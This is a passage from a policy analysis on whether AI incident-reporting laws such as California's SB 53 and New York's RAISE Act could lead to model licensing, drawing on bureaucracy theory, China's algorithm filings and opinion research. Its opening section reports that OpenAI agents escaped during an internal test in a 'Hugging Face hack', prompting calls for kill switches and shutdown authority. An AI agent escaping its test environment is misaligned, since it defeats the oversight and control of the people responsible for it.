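| Newsom's order, September | More kinds of incident | External evaluation; verification of safety frameworks | Compulsory "kill switch" | None described |
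| California recommendations, November | More kinds of incident | Testing and verification at every stage, with baseline standards set by the state | By state order in an emergency | None described, but a power to cap AI that designs its own successors |
| Becerra's plan, November | "Full incident reporting" | Independent verification | "Real shutdown authority" | None described |

These proposals may leave out permission before release partly because it would not have prevented the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, and the model mainly responsible was never meant for release. Monitoring and a means of shutting models down are more obvious remedies. A license would have helped only if it covered training or internal use, so the proposed cap deserves more attention from opponents of licensing than the audits do. If the state set a cap and let companies apply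 to exceed it, they would need permission to continue their research.

SB 53's failure to cover the hack did help its critics. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed, would have covered it. But the demand for audits came before any company had filed a report under SB 53. A July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly shows that an earlier version of the bill required yearly audits. Members of Congress also proposed a federal power to shut models down, though Congress had not passed a reporting law. The hack would probably have produced similar demands in California without SB 53, which makes it a common cause.

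SB 53 may have shaped the response. When Mission Local asked about the veto, Newsom's spokesperson said that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is the persistence Volokh describes, since the answer let the governor support stronger rules without admitting a mistake. It also directed attention to fixing the reporting law. A governor without such a law to fix might have considered something more drastic.

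### Would audits replace licensing or lead to it?

Audits could reduce the demand for licensing by answering the complaint that companies assess themselves. Legislators who only want someone to check the reports would be satisfied, and companies would still decide when to release their models. If an auditor missed something, people might blame the auditor and ask for better audits.

But audits could also bring licensing closer. If an auditor warned that a model was unsafe, the company released it anyway, and people died, the public would see that the company had ignored a warning the law forced it to obtain. Strict enforcement would then mean forbidding release without the auditor's approval, which is licensing even if the auditor is a private firm. An enforcement-need slope could therefore lead to licensing at the second step, even if the first could lead only to audits. Auditors might support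 the change, since it would make their services more valuable.

California has begun to create these auditors. Newsom signed one law that sets up a framework for independent verification organizations and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors. AI safety groups supported the first, SB 813, and tech trade associations opposed it, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The analysis calls the verification organizations "effectively super-auditors". They can judge whether a model goes beyond minimum compliance. Such a judgment could more easily become a condition of release than an audit like Illinois's, which checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The federal FRONTIER Act's verifiers would also judge whether precautions were adequate.

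The size of this indirect effect depends on both steps. If a reporting law raised the chance of compulsory audits by 30 percentage points, and audits raised the chance of licensing by 10 points, this route would add 3 points to the slope effect (30% of 10). If audits satisfied the public and lowered the chance of licensing by 10 points, it would subtract 3. The events of 2026 suggest that reporting laws have a fairly small effect on the chance of audits, because the demand for audits came mostly from the incidents and from ideas older than SB 53. The effect of audits on the chance of licensing depends on what happens when a company fails one. If the company is only fined, it still decides whether to release, but if it can't release until it passes, the auditor decides.

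## Agency mission creep: whether the office that collects reports comes to grant permission

In all the mechanisms so far, legislators and voters make the decision that leads to licensing. The office that receives the reports might also lead to licensing, either by asking legislators for the power to approve models or by acting as though its existing powers already included that power. The evidence for mission creep comes from research on agencies and from what these offices have done.

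### What officials want

The economist William Niskanen gave the best-known answer in his 1971 book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. He assumed that the head of an agency wants the largest possible budget, because salary, prestige and power tend to rise with it. He also assumed that the head knows what the agency's work costs and the legislature doesn't, so the head can make the legislature a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

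Suppose, with invented numbers, that an in-depth review of one safety report costs $60,000, and that Q reviews are worth 100Q − Q² thousand dollars to the legislature, so each extra review is worth less than the one before. Value exceeds cost by the most at 20 reviews, which are worth $1.6 million and cost $1.2 million. But the legislature would accept an offer of 40 reviews for $2.4 million, since that is what they are worth. The office would then do twice as many reviews as it should, and the public would gain nothing from having the office, because the reviews would cost as much as they are worth.

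If Niskanen is right, officials in a reporting office should want licensing, which takes far more staff. But they could also expand by reviewing more reports, without any new legal power. In New York, a charge on the largest developers funds the office. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended text of the RAISE Act, limits that charge to the cost of administering the duties in the act, so it could pay for more reviews but not for licensing.

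The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads often care more about autonomy than about size. They want a task their staff can manage, with no rival agency and few critics. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, long kept the FBI out of drug enforcement, which would have brought in more money and staff but might have corrupted some agents.

By this standard, licensing AI models is an unattractive job. Experts disagree about how to test for many of the dangers, developers would resent every delay, and the public would blame the office if a model it had approved caused a disaster. Checking whether reports arrive on time is much safer for the office. It might still ask for approval powers if a rival agency seemed about to get them.

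Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) describes how some American government departments, including the Post Office, gained the freedom to make policy between 1862 and 1928 after building a reputation among many different groups for unusual competence. Politicians then found it politically risky to oppose them. A new AI office would have to handle reports well for years before it had that sort of influence. But concern for its reputation could also make it act sooner. If an accident happened and the office already had a warning on file, people would ask why nobody had acted. Officials who fear that question might ask for the power to stop a release, or quietly urge developers to wait.

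Researchers have tested Niskanen's theory more than the others, with mixed results. *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat*, a 1991 collection edited by André Blais and Stéphane Dion, found that agencies usually ask for more money than they already have, but found only weak evidence that officials benefit personally from bigger budgets. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found in 1989 that faster-growing federal agencies did not pay their employees noticeably more. Julie Dolan reported in 2002 that senior federal executives wanted less spending than the general public did in most policy areas. By 1991 Niskanen had revised the theory to assume that officials want money they can spend freely rather than the largest total budget.

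These studies measured money, and an office could want more legal power without wanting a bigger budget. They still weaken the claim that agencies always try to grow, which is often the only support opponents of reporting offer for mission creep.

### How a filing could become an approval

An office that wanted a veto could try to get one without new legislation. It could make filings harder to complete, refuse to accept them, attach benefits to acceptance, or ask developers to wait.

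| Step | Example | Legal power needed | Position of New York's office |
|---|---|---|---|
| More detail | The form asks for evidence that a model is safe | Power to set the form or make rules | It sets the form and may consider further reporting duties |
| Rejection | Officials send a form back as incomplete | Power to decide when a filing counts | No express power |
| Tied benefits | A state contract requires an accepted filing | Control over the benefit | It publishes the list of developers that have filed, but controls few benefits |
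| Request to wait | An official asks for two more weeks before a release | None, though the request needs some threat or favor behind it | The act doesn't stop it from asking |

Rejecting a filing is the step that matters most in law. New York forbids a large developer to operate without a current disclosure statement "filed with the office". If a statement counts as filed when it arrives, officials who dislike it can only complain or seek a penalty. If it counts only when they accept it, the requirement is licensing, because they can make a developer's work illegal by doing nothing. The first reading is more natural, since the act never mentions acceptance. But officials would get repeated chances to test the second, because a developer must file again every two years, whenever ownership of a model changes, and after any material change to the information.

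The office also makes a few discretionary decisions that it could use to pressure developers. For example, a developer needs the office's agreement to send summaries of internal risk assessments less often than every three months, and the office could delay agreeing to get cooperation on something else. This would put very little pressure on a company that can afford to train a frontier model, since sending four summaries a year is a small burden for it.

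A developer may agree to delay a release, even when the request has no legal force, if refusing looks more expensive than waiting. Suppose a new model would earn $2 million a day, so that a two-week delay costs $28 million. If ignoring the request would raise the chance of a $400 million lawsuit by 10 percentage points, the expected cost of refusing is $40 million, and the developer should wait. The fines in the RAISE Act are far too small to have this effect, so the pressure would have to come from someone who can threaten a larger loss, such as the attorney general. In November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit is separate from the office that collects the reports, so the two would have to work together to make such a request persuasive.

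New York's Department of Financial Services, which houses the reporting office, has created a licensing system by regulation before. In 2015 it began requiring many cryptocurrency businesses to get a license, known as the BitLicense, although the legislature had passed no law on cryptocurrency. This is probably the best precedent for opponents who fear what the department might do with AI. But the department relied on a broad statute about financial products and services, and it already licensed similar businesses, such as money transmitters. The RAISE Act authorizes rules only "to implement the provisions of this article", and none of those provisions concerns approving a model.

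Critics worried about official discretion before the act reached its current form. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* cites a warning from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that some key definitions were too broad or unclear, which could invite arbitrary enforcement. The 2026 amendments addressed much of this by adopting California's definitions, and the remaining discretion mostly concerns information.

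### How the offices have grown

New York has the clearest proposal to give a reporting office something like a veto. The office is called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. In late October 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would let DIGIT limit the computing power developers use for training and for automated AI research, when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. State-licensed examiners would evaluate companies' safety practices, and the attorney general could ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York. If DIGIT set a limit but allowed exceptions, a developer would need the office's permission to exceed it.

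Nothing suggests that DIGIT asked for this. Its first full-time employee, a deputy director, had been announced only a month earlier, and the act's reporting duties had not yet begun. Gounardes, who also sponsored the original act, cited frightening headlines and said companies could not regulate themselves. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, gave StateScoop similar reasons, including the Hugging Face hack and the lack of federal policy. The case therefore supports the fear that legislators will seek further powers over developers, but not the theory that the agency pushes for them. DIGIT did give the sponsors an obvious place to put the new power, though they could have created an office in the same bill.

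California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, or Cal OES, which is far larger. A budget paper from the California State Senate lists $3 billion and 1,914 positions for it in 2026–27, nearly all for other work such as disaster recovery, homeland security and emergency communications. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, SB 53 requires Cal OES to set up channels for incident reports and risk assessments. The law does not give the office registration forms it could reject or a general power to make rules for developers. A different agency, the California Department of Technology, recommends changes to the definitions that decide which companies the law covers, and the legislature would have to adopt those changes.

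If Wilson is right, an emergency agency has little reason to want to judge AI models. It would also struggle to build the kind of reputation Carpenter describes, because the internal risk summaries it receives are confidential, so the public can't see how well it handles them. The new duties that California officials proposed in 2026 came from an order Governor Newsom issued after the Hugging Face hack.

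Cal OES could still demand more detail. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others lists the level of detail in safety frameworks as one of the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. One member of the report's writing group has since joined Cal OES, another Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Experts who can move easily between government and industry don't need a larger agency to advance their careers, which weakens one of Niskanen's assumptions.

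The European Union's AI Office has more staff working on AI and much stronger powers than either state office. It had 140 staff in 2026, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The trade publication Forkast put the total at about 165 after an expansion in August. That may still be too few. The think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

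On August 2, 2026, the office gained the power to demand information, get access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). This was a large increase in its powers, but the AI Act had scheduled it two years earlier. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that a separate regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the office exclusive oversight of AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, such as a chatbot that runs on its developer's own model.

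The omnibus is better evidence of mission creep than anything in California or New York. The European Commission proposed it, and the AI Office is part of the Commission, so officials were asking to expand their own role. But elected legislators had to agree, and the change gave the office more products to supervise without requiring developers to get approval for general-purpose models. The Commission was also postponing some of the AI Act's strictest rules. The same law delayed the rules for high-risk systems, some of which must be assessed before sale, until December 2027 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

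The American federal center fits none of the theories well. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It tests models that companies volunteer and cannot block any of them.

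Calls for a bigger center have come mostly from outside it. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, asked policymakers to give it more money and support. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved a bill in June that would authorize $20 million a year for the center. The bill's sponsor, Representative Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

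Meanwhile, the center was losing the independence and public standing that Wilson and Carpenter think agencies value. One director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned within months. The center stopped publishing its evaluations, and members of Congress asked why. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a news report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. If the center comes to control releases, it will probably be because the White House decided it should.

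### China's algorithm filing system

China comes closest to the sequence that opponents of reporting describe. In March 2022 it introduced a filing duty for recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see on services such as video apps. The duty applied to services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Providers had to submit their name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and similar details within 10 working days of launch. Because they could file after launching, officials could not use the filing to delay a launch.

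Rules from late 2022 extended this duty to AI-generated media, and rules from July 2023 applied it to generative AI. The 2023 text refers back to the 2022 procedure and also requires a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions". According to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in practice set up a second and much harder filing process for generative AI that the public can use, though the text reads like an extension of the old system to a new product. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, based this account on official documents and on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024.

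| | Original algorithm filing | Filing for public generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Within 10 working days after launch | Before launch |
| Materials | Basic details and a self-assessment | A security assessment, lists of blocked keywords, test questions, and accounts that let officials use the model |
| Official testing | Little or none; largely a formality | Sometimes several rounds, with changes to the model in between |
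| If officials never reply | The service keeps running | The launch stays on hold |

Scholars disagree about whether to call this registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, wrote that many companies only have to register their security assessments and don't need a license. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that officials treat registration more like licensing, because they withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with a model. The two accounts can be reconciled, since Zhang's describes the formal requirement and Sheehan's describes how officials apply it.

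Formally, Zhang has a strong case. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, in force since 2004, a ministry generally can't create a new license through its own rules. The 2023 rules call the procedure a filing and separately mention licenses that other laws may require. A draft from April 2023 would have made companies submit a security assessment before offering a service to the public. The final rules dropped that wording, but officials then brought back a pre-launch check through the second filing process. A Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later".

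Sheehan's description matters more to a developer. If the CAC can keep a public chatbot offline by not accepting its filing, the system is licensing in practice, at least for products aimed at the public. Tools for business customers face looser requirements, though officials seem to interpret "public" fairly broadly.

The system's strictness is hard to judge because the government publishes only successful filings. There were 190 by August 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 by the end of 2025, with 446 added that year. These figures show that the CAC approves many models, but not how long they waited or what their developers had to change. One of the lawyers said a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again.

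A lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with the work and was considering limiting thorough checks to high-risk models. By the end of 2025, local regulators had registered 435 applications through a separate route for products that add a service to a model already on file. An agency that wanted as much work as possible would not try to reduce the number of full reviews, so this fits Wilson's account better than Niskanen's.

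The Chinese case shows that officials can turn a filing into an approval without a law that openly creates a license, but it is much weaker evidence that the 2022 filing duty caused the change. The original filing remained a formality, and officials built the approval process beside it. Rules from 2018 already required security assessments for online services that could influence public opinion. The government had also controlled online content for decades, and the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave it a strong reason to extend that control to chatbots, which could produce forbidden political statements. Without the algorithm filing, officials would probably have used the security assessment alone, so the filing duty's effect on the move to approval could be close to zero.

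The filing did give the new controls a familiar name and procedure, which may have made them look milder. The case also shows that calling a requirement a "filing" does little to protect a company that can't realistically challenge officials in court. Independent courts help but don't fully protect companies, as the British crypto register in a later section illustrates.

### What American courts would stop

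Two Supreme Court decisions make it harder for a federal agency to turn a reporting law into a licensing law. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned an Environmental Protection Agency plan to cut emissions by shifting electricity generation away from coal. The Court ruled that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a question of great economic and political significance, and that an old or vague provision isn't enough. Under this rule, called the major questions doctrine, a federal agency that claimed a reporting law let it block frontier models would very likely lose.

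*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) deals with smaller claims of power. For 40 years, under Chevron deference, courts had accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable. Herring fishermen challenged a requirement that they pay for the federal observers on their boats, which the statute did not clearly authorize. The Court ended the deference and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency could no longer win just by arguing that "filed" in a statute might reasonably mean "filed and accepted".

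Neither decision limits what Congress can openly grant. Under *Loper Bright*, a statute may still leave some choices to an agency, and the court then checks only that the agency has stayed within the grant and acted reasonably. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, officials could set minimum standards for safety frameworks because the act would expressly require it. The RAISE Act 2.0 would likewise expressly give DIGIT its power over computing. The decisions protect developers from an agency that claims a power it was never given, but most of the growth in these offices has come from legislators and chief executives.

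The decisions also interpret federal law, so they don't bind state courts reading state statutes. New York has its own version of the principle. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down restrictions on indoor smoking that a public health council had adopted after the legislature repeatedly failed to agree on any. If DIGIT tried to create a license by regulation, a court could use the same reasoning against it. California forbids agencies to enforce general rules that they haven't formally adopted, so Cal OES couldn't turn an informal checklist into a binding requirement.

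Federal officials can avoid some of these limits by using a different statute. Export-control law, which the government used in June 2026 (covered in a later section), exempts most decisions from the usual procedures for making rules and challenging them in court. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that President Trump's executive order on AI also tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and relies on broad executive discretion. Neither export-control law nor the executive order depends on a reporting law.

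Informal pressure is harder for courts to control than formal decisions. A company can usually challenge a federal agency's decision only once it is final, and an official who calls to ask for two more weeks hasn't made a decision. A developer that complies therefore has nothing to appeal, but objecting may damage its relationship with officials it will deal with for years.

The Constitution limits how far regulators can go in pressuring companies, and the leading recent case involves the department that now houses DIGIT. In 2018 the National Rifle Association sued Maria Vullo, who headed the Department of Financial Services, for allegedly pressing insurers to stop doing business with the group. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if the allegations were true, she had violated the First Amendment by using her regulatory power to punish the NRA's speech. The ruling would help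 a developer whose regulator was trying to suppress its opinions, but it would be much less useful against a request to delay a model for safety reasons. Few developers would also be willing to wait six years, as the NRA did, to find out whether they could have released a model.

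## Political attitudes: whether living with a small rule makes people want a larger one

Legislators and agencies pay attention to voters, so a reporting law could also lead to licensing by changing what voters want. Unlike the voting-agenda argument, this one requires people's preferences to change. After living with a small rule for a few years, people would have to accept a larger one that they would otherwise have rejected. Researchers have found some evidence that this happens, and some that small rules make people less interested in large ones.

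### Foot in the door

Salespeople have long believed that a customer who agrees to something small will agree more readily to something big. The psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested this in two experiments in Palo Alto, California, published in 1966. In one, a caller asked housewives eight questions about the soaps they used. Three days later he called back and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards to list the household products. Of the women who had answered the soap questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who heard only the large request.

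In the other experiment, the large request was to put up a big, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn. About two weeks earlier, a different person had asked most of the residents for a small favor.

| Small favor | Share who later accepted the lawn sign |
|---|---|
| Display a small sign about safe driving | 76% |
| Sign a petition about safe driving | 48% |
| Display a small sign about keeping California beautiful | 48% |
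| Sign a petition about keeping California beautiful | 47% |
| None | 17% |

The petition about California's beauty nearly tripled the share who accepted the sign, even though the petition had nothing to do with road safety. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a favor start to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

Later researchers found much smaller effects. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), which pooled the early studies, reports a correlation of 0.17 even under the best conditions, compared with about 0.6 for the biggest gap in the lawn-sign experiment. In a study with two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.17 is roughly the difference between 30% and 46% of people agreeing. The technique also worked only when the request had some socially useful purpose.

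Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, pooled 37 results from foot-in-the-door experiments, in which a small request is followed by a larger one, and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. The figure may be too high, because all 37 results came from published studies, and studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. In the other experiments they reviewed, people who had just done something good tended to behave slightly worse. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes an attempt to repeat the original study in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country.

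Even a large effect on individuals would be weak evidence about legislatures. Suppose 70 of 100 members vote for a reporting law, and 35 of them already want licensing. The 30 who voted against reporting have no past agreement to be consistent with, so the effect could change the votes of only the other 35 supporters. If 5% of those 35 would have come to support licensing anyway, an effect as large as the one Ferguson and colleagues found would raise that to about 10%, adding roughly two votes. Elections would also replace some of the 35 with people who never voted on the reporting law.

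The circumstances also differ, because AI companies would lobby hard against licensing, whereas nobody tried to talk the housewives of Palo Alto out of the second request. The 1984 review found that the technique's success depended on whether people got an incentive for the first request, and legislators often do get something for their votes. Ferguson and colleagues cite one experiment closer to politics, in which people reported more support for a campus environmental fund after researchers had induced them to recycle. But a student gives up very little by supporting a fund.

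### What people infer from a law

Volokh's attitude-altering slope applies even to voters who never agreed to anything, as long as they know that a law exists. *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, gives the example of a person who knows only that peyote is illegal. That person might reasonably conclude that peyote is dangerous, because Congress probably consulted experts before banning it and is right most of the time. Volokh calls this the is-ought heuristic. People without time to study a question use the law as evidence about the answer, which makes them more likely to support other laws with the same justification.

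He thinks something like this happened with electronic surveillance. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that the police didn't need a warrant to record the phone numbers a person dialed. When Congress debated similar tracking of internet use in 2001, both sides mostly assumed that the phone ruling was right and argued over whether the internet was comparable.

Some advocates have counted on this effect. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted to ban all guns, wrote that the real purpose of banning assault weapons was to "desensitize the public to the regulation of weapons". But Congress let its assault weapons ban expire in 2004 and never banned handguns.

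Volokh expects the effect to be stronger when people have no firm views on a subject, judge policies case by case, trust the legal system, and find the question complicated. He describes these conditions as plausible but unproven. AI safety is complicated, and few voters can judge a frontier model. But many Americans already have strong feelings about AI. People are also less likely to treat a law as expert advice if they see it as a deal between politicians and an industry, and Anthropic's support for SB 53 could give that impression.

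The effect also depends on what people think the law is for. In another post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh considers cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Some people will conclude from them that the government may photograph lawbreakers, and others that it may record everything that happens in public. Only the broader conclusion helps a later plan to put cameras all over the city. A reporting law for AI likewise has a narrow justification, that the public should know how companies manage severe risks. Only its broader justification, that the state should decide which models are safe enough, supports licensing.

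People may drift toward the broader reading as similar laws accumulate. Volokh argues that this happened with intellectual property. Copyright, trademark and publicity rights each have important but different limits, so people remember only the shared idea that the government can turn words and symbols into property. The AI reporting laws are less likely to mislead people in this way because they share the same limit. None of them makes a developer wait for approval, and each new state law that copies the template keeps that limit.

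The heuristic could even reduce support for licensing. Someone who concludes that peyote is dangerous because Congress banned it should also conclude that frontier models are not so dangerous, since legislators looked into them and asked only for reports. Voters could infer from a reporting law's existence that AI is dangerous, or from its mildness that the danger is under control, probably depending on what they hear about it. A news story about the law's definition of catastrophic risk would alarm them, while Governor Newsom's description of California's rules as "nation-leading" would reassure them. Many voters won't know about the law at all, so it can't change their minds.

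A first step might also make the next one look moderate. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects* describes an experiment in which people split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. When the researchers added an expensive camera, people preferred the mid-priced one to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Volokh suggests that once a small rule is in force, people stop considering having no rule and start considering something more drastic, so a rule between the small one and the drastic one becomes more appealing.

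Licensing now looks like a middle option next to the ban on superintelligent AI that Sanders and Casar want. But they would presumably have proposed the ban even if no state had passed a reporting law. Having no state rules is also still under discussion, since members of Congress keep proposing to override them.

### Court rulings on marriage and abortion

The best-known test of whether a legal decision changes opinion concerns the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling that same-sex couples have a right to marry. Before the ruling, Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck ran an experiment with 1,673 people, according to Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017). Half read an invented expert forecast that the Court would probably rule in favor of same-sex marriage, and half read that it probably wouldn't. Tankard and Paluck report in *The Effect of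 a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* that people who expected a favorable ruling thought other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, and were more supportive themselves.

Only the first of these effects appeared when the ruling came. Tankard and Paluck surveyed another 1,063 people five times between March and July 2015. After the decision, people thought public support was higher and would keep growing, but their own opinions didn't change. The jump in perceived support was twice as large as the rise in actual support over the previous 15 years, according to *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, a Behavioral Scientist article by members of Paluck's research group.

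The group then studied the 2022 ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion. After a draft leaked, people's own opinions again stayed the same, but this time they came to think more Americans supported legal abortion, a shift in the opposite direction from the ruling. The shift was half as large as the one in 2015. Clark, Paluck and colleagues, in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, found the same pattern in 10,107 interviews and argue that heavy news coverage of opposition to the ruling contributed to it. If so, people learn what others think mainly from the public reaction to a decision. A law that requires AI companies to file documents doesn't prompt parades or protests, so voters probably don't learn much about each other's views from it.

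Opinions may follow the law more closely over longer periods. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* summarizes research which found that antigay attitudes were already softening before places legalized same-sex marriage and softened much faster afterwards. The change already under way could have led to both the new laws and the later shift in attitudes.

Legislators' perceptions of public opinion could still affect how they vote. A legislator who privately favors licensing might vote for it after concluding, from the easy passage of a reporting law, that voters want AI regulated, even if voters' views had not changed. This would add to the slope effect, though the legislator could learn the same thing from an opinion poll.

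### Stockholm's congestion charge

In January 2006 Stockholm began charging drivers to enter or leave the inner city on weekdays. About two-thirds of residents had opposed the charge, and the mayor had promised not to introduce it. The city ran it as a trial until the summer and held a referendum in September, in which 53% voted to keep it. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that support had reached about 70% by 2011. The conservative and liberal parties that had opposed the charge later agreed to raise it substantially, and the left and green parties complained only that the increase was too small and came too late. In 2016 the peak charge rose by 75%.

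This is strong evidence that people can come to want more of a rule after living with it. Eliasson compared six surveys from 2004 to 2011 and found that support for the charge had grown in every group, while beliefs about its effects had changed only a little. The charge cut traffic into and out of the center by about 22%, but that success seems to explain little of the growth in support. Changes in how much people personally gained or lost also explained little of it. More than half of the change in attitudes went unnoticed by the people themselves, who did not remember having been so opposed.

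Comparing cities helps rule out a general change in European opinion. Residents of Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge, held views much like those Stockholm's residents had held before the trial. Residents of the three cities were also similar in other respects, such as concern for the environment, so experience of the charge seems to have changed opinion in Stockholm.

Volokh notes on The Volokh Conspiracy that some people will call desensitization what others call learning. A person unsure about licensing might welcome a first step that provides evidence about it, but not one that merely gets everyone used to regulation. Stockholm looks more like a case of people getting used to a rule, because support rose so much more than belief in the benefits. In that respect, it supports the worry about reporting laws.

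The change need not last. Gothenburg introduced a similar charge in 2013, and *The Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2017) reports that support there rose at first, mainly because of status quo bias, and then started to fall. Support was still rising in Stockholm, where the charge had cut traffic and travel times more widely.

Drivers in Stockholm noticed the congestion charge every working day, but hardly anyone outside a few companies and agencies will ever deal with a frontier AI report. The charge also raised money for roads and public transport, which gave Stockholm's politicians a reason to like it that no reporting law provides. They then raised the price of the same trip, and the equivalent for AI would be larger fines or shorter deadlines. Making drivers apply for permission to enter the city would be closer to licensing, and the rise in support for the charge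 is no evidence that drivers would have accepted that.

### When a small rule reduces demand for a larger one

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat in 1995. A thermostat calls for more heat when a room is colder than its setting and stops when the room warms up. Wlezien's version has three quantities:

Demand for more regulation = preferred level − current level

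Christopher Wlezien's "The Public as Thermostat" (1995) used American surveys and budgets from the 1970s to the early 1990s and found that when the government spent more on defense or social programs, public demand for further spending tended to fall. If opinion on AI works the same way, a reporting law should satisfy some of the demand that might otherwise go toward licensing.

Suppose we rate the strictness of AI rules on a scale where no rule is 0, reporting is 3 and licensing is 8. Voters' preferred levels are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and each voter supports whichever option is closer to their preferred level. If there is no rule, everyone above 4 prefers licensing to the status quo, which is 60% of voters. Once a reporting law is in force, only those above 5.5 do, which is 45%, so licensing loses its majority even though nobody's preferred level has changed.

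An accident could hide this effect. If it made every voter want rules 2 points stricter, support for licensing would be 65% with the reporting law in force and 80% without it. A pollster who had measured 60% before the law and 65% after it might wrongly conclude that living with reporting had made people want licensing.

| | No reporting law | Reporting law |
|---|---|---|
| Support for licensing before the accident | 60% | 45% |
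| Support for licensing after the accident | 80% | 65% |

The example assumes that voters know about the reporting law and that none of them ranks the middle option below both extremes. The thermostatic effect would be weak if few people had heard of the law.

Experiments on climate policy support the same conclusion. In six experiments published in 2019, one with people involved in making policy, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that participants were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also support a "nudge" that enrolled households in green electricity plans unless they opted out. The nudge would have cut emissions much less than the tax, but it seemed to offer a painless solution. When the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve, offering it no longer reduced support for the tax.

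In a 2017 study, Seth Werfel surveyed more than 10,000 people in Japan and asked a randomly chosen group of them to report what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident. This group was less likely than the others to support a tax on carbon emissions, and the effect was larger among those who had done more. Werfel's evidence suggested that listing their own efforts made people feel that enough progress had been made.

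These findings fit the "AI is handled" reading of a reporting law, but they also suggest that voters may stop seeing the law as a substitute for licensing if campaigners or journalists explain that it lets companies write their own safety standards. Participants stopped seeing the nudge as a substitute for the tax in much the same way. A serious incident could also change voters' minds. Supporters of licensing therefore have some reason to criticize a reporting law even after voting for it, and opponents have a reason to praise it.

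Both experiments measured opinions just after people had thought about the smaller measure, so they don't show whether the effect lasts for the years a legislature might take to move from reporting to licensing. The evidence from Stockholm covers a longer period, and support for stricter rules grew there. The results may differ because Stockholm residents could feel the charge working, while participants in the experiments had only read about a policy or recalled their own small efforts.

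### American opinion on AI

Americans wanted AI regulated before any state had a reporting law. In 2023, the Pew Research Center asked people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they worried more that the government would regulate it too little or too much, and 67% chose too little. In a Pew report from April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, 58% of all adults said the same about AI in general. The two surveys asked different groups about different things, so the lower figure in 2025 doesn't show that demand was falling.

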